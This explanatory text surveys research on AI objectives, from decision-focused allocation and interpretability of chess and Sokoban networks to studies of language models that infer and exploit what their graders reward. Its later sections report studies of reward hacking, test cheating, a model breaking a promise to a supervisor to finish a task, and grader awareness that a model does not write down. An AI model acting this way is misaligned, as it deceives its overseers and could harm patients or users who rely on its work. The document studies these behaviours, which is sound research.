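The usual way to allocate by benefit, predict-then-optimise, has two stages. A model estimates how much each patient would gain, and a separate program finds the allocation of the available places with the greatest total gain. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on 500 simulated patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. Choosing by estimated gain scored 18–25% higher than choosing patients whose risk was above a threshold, even though both methods used equally accurate predictions. This is unsurprising, because the simulation scored both methods on the same kind of gain that the first was designed to maximise.

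In a two-stage system, each intermediate number is supposed to estimate how much a patient would benefit. The estimate may be bad, but researchers can check it against patients' outcomes.

The alternative is decision-focused training, which adjusts the model according to how good the final allocation is. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure this by what is lost through acting on the predictions:

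regret = true gain from the best choice − true gain from the choice made

Take the intensive-care bed again, where the true gains are 1.6 QALYs for patient A and 1.92 for patient B, and compare two sets of predictions:

| Predicted gain for A | Predicted gain for B | Total squared error | Who gets the bed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.11 | A | 0.32 |
| 0 | 50 | 2,314 | B | 0 |

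The first row's predictions are better estimates, but training on regret favours the second row's because they give the bed to the right patient, even though a gain of 50 QALYs is absurd. Training on regret would not push the 50 down towards 1.92.

Regret is difficult to train on directly. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the choice unchanged, so regret gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the parameters. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace it with a smoother penalty. In this example, the penalty is zero when B's predicted gain exceeds A's by at least 0.16, half the true difference. It is therefore also zero for predictions of 0 for A and 50 for B.

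Decision-focused training doesn't always distort a model's predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, under certain conditions, the predictions that minimise their penalty on average are the true expected values. But a real model has limited data and flexibility, so it will make some errors. Decision-focused training allows large errors about patients far above or below the cut-off if that helps the model rank the patients near it.

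A maternal-health programme in India has tested this outside a simulation. The charity ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many gradually stop listening, and health workers have time to phone only a few of them each week. A model predicts how likely each woman is to start or stop listening, with a call and without one. The system turns those probabilities into an index of how worthwhile a call to each woman would be, and health workers call the women with the highest index.

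*Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023) compared the two ways of training this model in a six-week study of 9,000 women. Of the two, only the decision-focused model planned calls that significantly reduced the decline in listening. The researchers found that this model concentrated on predicting well for the women who mattered most when choosing whom to call.

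For the charity, that is a good reason to prefer the decision-focused model. But a health worker shouldn't use the model's probabilities to judge how much a call would help a particular woman, because the model was trained to produce a good list of calls rather than accurate probabilities for each woman. Even perfect probabilities would only describe whether she listens to the messages, not her health or her baby's. The system can therefore calculate each week's list as its designers intended without calculating the health benefit the programme exists to provide.

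## What have researchers found inside networks that choose moves?

Researchers have found plans inside networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and have changed the networks' moves by interfering with those plans. But the chess network sometimes finds the winning move and then plays another. The Sokoban network seems to choose between plans by a learned rule rather than by comparing the reward each would earn.

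### Why games make a good test

In chess, a computer can often prove that a move wins, so researchers can collect thousands of positions with a known right answer and look for that answer inside the network. They can't do the same for sepsis treatment, because nobody can say for certain which dose would have been best for a particular patient.

A game's objective is also exact. In the version of Sokoban that researchers use, the player earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Finishing a level with four boxes in 60 steps earns 4 + 10 − 6 = 8 points. Anyone can calculate a plan's score and compare it with the score of the plan the network chose.

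### Four ways to look inside

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one set of numbers, called activations, into the next.

If a probe can predict, say, the move the network will play two turns later, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. The probe may also be computing part of the prediction itself, so researchers often train the same probe on a network with random parameters for comparison.

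Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the network on two boards that are almost identical, except that one has, say, an extra pawn that spoils the winning move. The researcher then copies the activations of one part of the network from the run with the extra pawn into the run without it. If the winning move becomes much less likely, that part carried information the network needed. This shows where the information is, but not what the network calculates with it.

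In ablation, the researcher switches off part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero. A large effect suggests that the network relies on that part, although zero may be an unusual enough value to disrupt the network by itself. A small effect doesn't show that the part is unused, because another part may be able to take over.

Steering means pushing a network's activations in a chosen direction and seeing how the output changes. A hard enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so researchers compare the result with pushes in random directions. Even a clear result shows only that the direction can influence the choice of move, and the network may rarely use it in ordinary play.

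### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass over the board, which is enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could play this well by looking ahead, or by recognising patterns such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once.

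Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to know which ones to examine. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

They found three kinds of evidence for look-ahead:

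- Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to take a 50% chance down to 13%. On each board they also took the largest effect from any of the 61 squares with no obvious role, and this averaged only 0.55.
- One component in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controls this link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.
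- A probe could read off the third move with 92% accuracy.

Together these are strong evidence that the network looks ahead on puzzles like these. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves, but that this varies a lot between positions.

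A network can represent future moves without calculating its objective, which is to win. To choose by that objective, it would also have to estimate how likely each sequence of moves is to lead to a win, and compare the estimates. Jenner and colleagues studied only the best sequence in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares it with others.

### Winning moves that disappear

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would play if each layer were its last, by cancelling the contributions of all later layers. The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles. Many of the puzzles it failed were what they call forgotten puzzles, where the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the final layer.

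The researchers applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to a larger collection of puzzles. They also required that the network assign each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves were on the board. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

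Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these boards and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

They then took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the network still ranked the correct move first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the single link in layer 12 made the correct move lose first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the component's other 4,095 links instead. When they cut both the layer 12 link and a similar link in the next layer, which partly acts as a backup, the share rose to 44.4%. So look-ahead was necessary for a large share of these solutions. The network may have reached some of the others by recognising a pattern, or the information may have travelled by other routes.

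### The value estimate

Leela's network has a second output, the value head, which predicts whether the player will win, draw or lose. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head predicts a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

This doesn't mean that the network had worked out that its move was worse. To get the figure, Sandmann and colleagues had to play each move and run the network again on the new board. On the original board, the value head doesn't predict a win:

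| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The 21.6% is about right for a player who will probably miss the winning move. On average, the network gives that move a probability of 16.9%, and its chance of winning after playing it is about 76%, so the move contributes about 13 percentage points and all the other moves together contribute about 10.

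A system that did choose by these value estimates would solve most of the puzzles. Leela's tree search does something close to this, since it tries out moves and averages the value head's predictions for the resulting positions. With a limit of 8 positions, the full program finds the correct move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with a limit of 800 it does so in 97.8%. The network on its own finds none of the correct moves, because the researchers selected only puzzles that it gets wrong.

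### Is the training signal to blame?

Leela's policy learns from a tree search rather than directly from wins. During training, the search examines each position and visits promising moves more often, and training adjusts the policy to match each move's share of the visits. If the search also preferred the quiet moves in forgotten puzzles, the network would be following its training signal correctly, and the error would come from the signal.

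Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search used in training on every puzzle. On the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the correct move was the most visited in 99.4% of them. In these positions, the network therefore departs from its training signal as well as from the goal of winning.

It may seem odd that training would produce a last layer that throws away right answers. But the last layer is usually a great help. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the version without the last layer had a rating of 1670 and the full network had 2268. The researchers also measured how far each version's probabilities were from the training target, where lower is better:

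| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Next-to-last layer | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Last layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |

Across the two sets combined, the average is 1.21 at the next-to-last layer and 0.98 at the last. The last layer therefore brings the network closer to its target overall, even though it spoils more than a quarter of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues think that positions like the forgotten puzzles probably never occurred in training, in which case training would not have corrected the habit.

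### Steering against caution

The researchers suspected that the habit was a preference for safe play. They used measures of king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with handwritten evaluation rules, to calculate how the moves favoured at each layer would affect both. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

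They then used positions from ordinary games to find a direction in the activations that changes how much weight the network gives to reducing the opponent's threats. When they pushed the next-to-last layer's activations to lower that weight, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had not used any of those puzzles to choose the direction or strength of the push. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved.

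Steering might work only because it makes the network play more aggressively, and aggressive moves often solve puzzles. The correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the network hadn't solved at any layer, so it does more than restore forgotten answers.

Sandmann and colleagues examined part of this objection. Among 31 of Stockfish's measures, those that better distinguish captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves also tend to work better for steering. But three of the four safety measures worked better than this trend would predict. When they steered the network in layer 2, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds still appeared in the last layer, as one would expect if steering weakens whatever happens there.

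This makes caution a likely cause of much of the forgetting, but the researchers say they can't describe how the network implements that caution. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one. They also used Stockfish's measures as stand-ins for whatever the network itself represents.

The forgotten puzzles haven't been fully explained, but they show that finding a calculation inside a network isn't enough to establish how the network decides. Someone who knew only about Leela's look-ahead would have predicted that Leela plays the checkmates it finds. A treatment network could likewise compute in its middle layers which drug gives the better chance of survival, then recommend the usual drug instead because its last layer favours common treatments.

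### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by a model-free method, without being given a model of the game to plan with. They used probes to find plans in the network's activations and showed that changing those plans changed its moves. The plans appeared during training at the same time as the network's ability to play better with extra computing time. Bush and colleagues thought the planning looked like a search that works from both ends at once.

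Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process to the parameters of a network of the same design. The network stores its activations in 96 channels, which are grids laid out like the board, and 59 of them hold the plan. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the player will push it right.

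When the researchers erased what these 59 plan channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%. When the researchers edited the channels for box movements, the network took a different action 86.3% of the time.

Editing the channels for the player's own movements worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels don't matter while the player is pushing a box. Editing with a probe for the player's movements worked 20.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the moves.

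The network builds a plan in small steps. It first marks squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its connections then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. These connections are stronger for going straight than for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't go on. If a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it from the wall and erase it, which lets another route grow from an earlier junction. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

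The network trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares. It could solve a zigzag level on boards of up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones. On big boards, the numbers in the plan channels fade as the path gets longer, and in one level the plan couldn't extend beyond 10–15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant connections by 1.2, the network could solve the zigzag on boards of up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

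The original network's final stage accepts only 10 by 10 boards, so for larger boards the researchers replaced that stage with a probe that predicts the next action. The probe adds its own errors, but they can't explain why the plan itself fades.

### Does the Sokoban network score its plans?

Taufeeque and colleagues think the numbers in the plan channels work somewhat like value estimates. Targets raise the numbers and walls lower them, and the network chooses the route with the higher numbers.

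An estimate of reward would also have to include the cost of each step, and these numbers don't. The network normally takes the shorter of two routes because it builds paths one square at a time, and the shorter path usually connects the box to the target first. The researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and preset the network's activations so that both routes were two squares from completion. The network took the longer route, although the six extra pushes cost 0.6 points. When they preset the longer route to be three squares from completion and the shorter route two, the network took the shorter one.

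This is a separating case because a system that compared rewards would choose the shorter route both times, whereas the rule "take the route that connects first and most strongly" fits both results. The evidence comes from only one level, with activations that the researchers set by hand, so it doesn't show that the rule greatly lowers the network's score in ordinary play. The same kinds of plan channels and connections also developed in four more networks of the same design that started training from different random parameters.

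Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a working example of a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. The evidence for search is good, because the network extends several routes, abandons those that fail and chooses among the rest. Whether it has an objective is more debatable. It could be described as having learned the objective of connecting boxes to targets quickly, or as having a rule for growing paths and no separate objective.

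The network also has a value head, which predicts the total reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the value head counts the active squares in the plan channels. If so, the network estimates the penalty for a plan's steps, but in an output that doesn't choose the moves. They leave some of the network's behaviour unexplained, such as what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

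### Messier objectives

The game studies are most useful as proof that training can produce a network that plans ahead even though nobody programmed it to, and that such a network can still override a correct plan or choose between plans by something other than the reward. The same could be true of a treatment policy or a language model, but the studies don't show how often it is.

The methods are harder to transfer. Sandmann and colleagues could identify forgotten puzzles because they knew the winning moves. Leela's last layer sometimes replaces a good move with a bad one and sometimes does the reverse. If the middle layers of a sepsis network ranked one dose highest and the last layer ranked another highest, a researcher who didn't know which dose was better couldn't tell which of these had happened.

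Results from one language model may not hold for another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a strict test for whether a model is planning a later word. Part of the model's activity must point to that word in advance. Suppressing that activity must change the next word and at least one of the words in between, and remove the planned word from the text.

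Nainani and colleagues applied the test to a rhyming task in which other researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, planned ahead. Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku represented "rabbit" before starting the second line. When those researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, also ended its line with "habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had chosen the word in advance. On programming problems, Gemma planned some words and improvised others, sometimes one right after the other. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may plan more.

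Haiku's activity contained the word it planned to end the line with, but a planned word isn't an objective. The finding doesn't show that the activity also contained any estimate of how a reader, or the process that scored Haiku's answers in training, would rate the couplet.

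## Do language models work out what their graders will reward?

Some language models work out what their graders will reward, at least some of the time. Researchers have changed what models believe about their graders, the automated processes that score their answers, and found that the models' choices changed to match. This happened even when the models had also learned that their developers wanted the opposite. The most direct evidence comes from versions of one model that had no safety training, mostly on short coding tasks.

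### Getting the score without the goal

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader might score answers in training or in a test, or monitor the model in use. A model that earns high rewards purely by habit isn't reward-seeking in this sense, because it doesn't need any beliefs about a grader.

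Suppose a developer trains a language model to write hospital discharge letters. The grader awards one point for each of ten topics, including allergies, on which the letter makes a definite statement. Most patients' records cover allergies, so an accurate letter scores 10. If a patient's records don't mention allergies, an honest letter says that they are unknown and scores 9. Writing "no known allergies" instead would score 10, but could lead to a fatal allergic reaction.

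A model that predicts these scores and writes the second letter has computed its training signal perfectly but ignored the intended goal, which is a letter that the next doctor can rely on. The CoinRun networks that ran past the coin failed differently, because they missed the reward as well. A hospital would therefore be wrong to feel reassured just because its letter-writing model computes what it was trained on.

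For all the other patients, a model that predicts what the grader will reward and a model that aims for accuracy write the same letters, so nobody could tell the two models apart by reading any number of those letters.

Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more varied training cases may not stop reward-seeking either, although Langosco and colleagues improved their CoinRun networks by moving the coin in a few training levels. Suppose the developer notices the problem with allergies, corrects the grader and adds more patients with incomplete records. A model that works out what the new grader rewards will write honest letters for those patients and get full marks. Training then would not push the model to decide differently, and the model may still write a false letter wherever the grader has another flaw.

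### Changing what a model believes

To distinguish the two models, a researcher needs a case where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, and the model recognises the difference. The researcher can describe such a conflict in the prompt, but models can recognise this as a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues show, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. In another, a model's decision to side with users looked like loyalty to them, but the reason it gave was that graders would reward that choice.

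The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (an organisation that tests AI models for deception), therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader prefers a particular style of code. They then trained the model they were studying to predict the text of these documents, the same way a language model first learns from ordinary text. The documents describe the grader's preference but never show an AI model acting on it, because the model under study could then imitate that behaviour.

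The researchers chose three matters of style with no right answer: whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, whether to build a list in one line or with a loop, and whether code should recover from errors or stop.

### Why the grader needs an opponent

At first, each set of documents described the preferences of only one authority. The researchers tested this method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it failed to show which one. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law favoured one-line lists. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote one-line lists. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

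A model whose only goal was to help its users could cause the same confusion. If it learned that the grader prefers one-line lists, it might write them because it used that preference as evidence of what users want.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on documents that gave the grader and users opposite preferences. The first copy's documents describe a grader that prefers one-line lists and users who prefer loops, and the second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Each copy gets about 4,600 documents on the grader and about 4,600 on users, matched for total length. If the first copy writes more one-line lists than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users', and a tendency to please users cannot explain the difference.

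They measure the difference on a scale called log odds. If a copy uses a style in a share p of its answers, the odds are p/(1 − p), and

gap = log(odds when the grader prefers the style) − log(odds when the other authority prefers it)

Suppose the first copy writes one-line lists in 80% of its answers and the second in 50%. The odds are 4 and 1, so the gap is log 4, or about 1.4. A difference in percentages would be misleading for a style that the model already uses nearly all the time. A rise from 98% to 99.5% is only 1.5 percentage points, but it also multiplies the odds by about 4 and gives the same gap. A negative gap means that the model sides with the other authority. (Before calculating the odds, the researchers add one imaginary answer in each style, so that a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't make the gap infinite.)

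### Checking the method on models with known targets

This measurement could point to the grader for reasons unrelated to the model. To check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They gave the model tasks in which these parties wanted different things, told it whom to please, and kept the runs where it complied. Then they had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained it on the edited runs.

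On short programming tasks, each version of the model more often followed the preferences of the party it was trained to please, in every comparison. For example, the version trained to please the grader wrote one-line lists 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were reversed.

The method did less well with the version trained to please users, whose average gap slightly favoured the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method. They say that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, that this version had learned its target least well, and that its gaps had still moved towards users.

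This explanation is plausible, but it makes the size of a single gap hard to interpret. The documents about one authority may also be more convincing than those about another. Comparisons between versions of the same model are safer because the documents are the same for every version.

### Four stages of o3's training

The main comparison uses o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different stages, from a reinforcement learning run for capabilities that included no safety training. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control, since a fictional law about coding style should have little influence. They fine-tuned 36 models for each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairings, three styles and two directions.

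Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on longer coding exercises and on tasks with an ethical dilemma.

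The change could have explanations other than reward-seeking. Later checkpoints might learn the documents better, which would strengthen any preference they already had. They might also reason for longer, which would give them more chances to recall the documents. The researchers examined these explanations and several others, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the change.

### A promise to a supervisor

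Because a model's choice of quotation marks hardly matters, Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership strictly demands honesty, and the other copy read the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that required a restricted tool. To get access to the tool, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use it, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

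The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages using the formula above.

| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

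The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so reading that the leadership demands honesty had little effect when the documents also said the grader rewards completion. The rate fell to 9% when the documents said the grader rewards honesty, even though they also said the leadership wanted the task finished.

The early checkpoint's rate instead fell well below the starting level with either set of documents. The researchers suspect this is because all the documents discuss honesty, which may make any model exposed to them somewhat more honest.

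They found the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The grader's supposed preference had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

Højmark and colleagues expect this kind of honesty to be brittle, although the 9% could be read as an encouraging sign that rewarding honesty makes the model honest. If the model keeps its promises because it thinks the grader is checking for honesty, it may stop keeping them when it thinks nobody is checking.

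In one run that the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs automatic tests and would mark an honest refusal as a failure because it would not pass them. It made the promise and broke it. The checkpoint explicitly predicted what the grader would reward, then made a choice that fit the prediction.

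As with a model that writes out QALY arithmetic, the written reasoning may not have caused the choice. The main result doesn't depend on that reasoning, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs and compared the resulting choices. But the result doesn't show how the model uses its beliefs. The model might predict a score for each option and pick the higher-scoring one, or it might have a habit of doing whatever it associates with graders, and either would produce a large gap.

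### Models that learned to cheat

A good measure of reward-seeking should probably give a high score to a model that has learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks with rewards for passing automatic tests, and both had learned to cheat on the tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them, so the two models provided an independent check.

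On short programming tasks, the researchers measured how much more often each model wrote one-line lists when the grader preferred them. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned how these models cheat. This suggests the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders along with specific ways of cheating.

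The smaller change in Kimi is hard to interpret. The researchers reused their documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and a model from another company may not treat either as relevant to itself. Redwood Research also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi.

Højmark and colleagues describe *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) as closely related work. Marks and colleagues gave a model documents about which answers get high scores from reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and found that the model then behaved accordingly. They deliberately built the model to exploit reward models' biases so that others could practise detecting a hidden objective. Their result shows that a model can act on what it has read about its grader. The o3 result is evidence that training for capabilities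 can produce this tendency without anyone intending it.

### Limits of the method

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, which is now more than a year old. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may behave differently. Nearly all the tasks were short programming problems. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and a model that reasons about graders when it writes code may not do so when it chats with a patient.

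The models could often report an implanted belief when asked directly but fail to use it in a task, especially a complicated one. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't recall the documents. The researchers had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. They couldn't be sure what a gap of zero meant for an unfamiliar model.

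Each rate comes from only one fine-tuned copy. To estimate how much the rate varies by chance, the researchers used an earlier version of the method to train five copies of a smaller model on overlapping samples of the same documents. Their rates differed by at most 6 percentage points, much less than the difference between 87% and 9%, but separate sets of documents might have produced more variation.

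Fine-tuning could also have changed the models in ways nobody intended. The researchers didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

### Grader awareness that a model doesn't write down

Anthropic has looked for a similar tendency in its own models and reports what it finds in system cards, the documents of test results it publishes for each major release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes training tasks in which the model speculated about a grader in its reasoning, although nothing in the task clearly indicated that anyone was grading it. For example, while preparing a social-media post for a business, the model listed what the grader would probably check. Anthropic found this worrying because it implied that the model put appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding. These cases occurred fairly early in training, and Anthropic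 saw no clear instances in the final model.

A model might also represent a grader without writing about it. To look for this, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the training of Opus 4.8. A second network translated the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each episode into short English descriptions, one for each point. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions were about a grader.

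In about 5% of the episodes, the model's internal processing involved grading, although neither the prompt nor anything the model had written mentioned it. In 0.5%, the model appeared to adapt its work to exploit the grader instead of doing what the task intended. The 0.5% includes episodes in which the prompt did mention grading, and many of those may be harmless.

Anthropic warns that it doesn't trust these methods to give precise rates. The 5% could be too low, because 50 points are a small fraction of an episode. The translating network's output can also contain made-up details. The figure is an average over training, so it may not describe the released model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the company's methods, adds that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That concern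 applies here because a Claude model did the judging.

Even so, the finding is a reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning alone, and the o3 study is another. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The checkpoints therefore took at least some of those actions without mentioning a grader.

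Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Steering against the grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an experiment in which researchers used steering to test whether a model's awareness of a grader affects what it does. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model released with different safeguards, and the researchers used another version that differed from the released model in important ways.

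In coding tasks from training, grader awareness was more common in those that Anthropic had classed as having a high risk of teaching the model to exploit its grader, and in those tasks it increased as training went on. Most of the time, the model seemed only to register that a grader would score its work, but in some cases there was evidence that it was choosing its actions to satisfy the grader.

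The researchers found a direction for steering by comparing the model's activity on a sentence about an assistant writing code with its activity on similar sentences that mentioned grading. They then pushed the activity away from grading while the model worked on the high-risk tasks. With this steering, the model was less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions.

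The model's reward for its behaviour also fell. The researchers kept the push gentle enough that the quality of the writing hardly suffered, so the reward probably didn't fall just because the answers became incoherent. It fell most for the direction that most specifically represented exploiting a grader.

This is stronger evidence than the 5% figure because it suggests that the model's representation of a grader helped it earn reward in these tasks. But the effects were mostly on how the model presented its work, and the researchers noticed little change in its solutions. The experiment also doesn't show that the model predicted a score for each possible answer. Thinking of a grader might simply have triggered presentation habits that had earned reward before.

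Anthropic found little grader awareness in records of the model's use within the company. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training tasks must also have encouraged the habits. The company says these results don't give it cause for concern about the model's alignment, but that excessive grader awareness could affect how well trained behaviour carries over to real use.

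### Reward as an end or a means

Proponents of the view that reward isn't a trained model's goal distinguish two kinds of "reward hacking". A model can find an unintended way to produce work that scores well, as with the false discharge letter, or it can try to raise the score for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates it. They argue that almost all the cheating observed in language models is of the first kind, and so doesn't refute their view, which is about whether models value the score itself. They point to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, and it almost never did.

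A model's stated reasons don't settle the question either. If it writes that an action will get a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a common idea about how AI systems think, or seeking the reward for the sake of something else. These explanations must be ruled out before the remark can show that the model values reward itself.

The proponents suggest looking for models that reliably choose a reward over finishing the task when they can't have both. The promise experiment comes fairly close to this. When the late o3 checkpoint read that the grader rewards honesty, it usually left the task unfinished, although the leadership supposedly wanted it done. But finishing would have meant breaking a promise, so the model had another possible reason to stop. The experiment also didn't test whether the model would interfere with the scoring.

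Language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The proponents therefore no longer think that language models are like the rubbish-collecting robot, which knew nothing about the button when its training began. They now think it more likely than they did in 2022 that a model could come to value reward, but they still predict that standard training won't produce such a model by itself.

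Højmark and colleagues don't try to determine whether a model wants its grader's approval for its own sake, or wants it because it has some other goal and expects the developers to retrain it if it scores badly. The two motives would look the same in their experiment as long as the scores have consequences.

A model that values approval for its own sake and a model that wants approval only to avoid retraining might both write a letter falsely stating "no known allergies" during training. The difference between them would matter on a ward where they believe nobody can retrain them. The first might go on writing what it thinks a grader would like. The second would no longer have that reason to write the false letter, but it wouldn't have gained a reason to write an honest one.

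## Can the objective be read off from a model's choices or its own account?

A model's choices can rule out some objectives, but they can't identify a single one unless we assume something about what the model believes and how well it pursues its goals. The model's own account is unreliable too. In tests on medical decisions, language models' statements about their priorities often predicted their choices poorly, although some models could partly report preferences that researchers had trained into them.

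### Many rewards for the same behaviour

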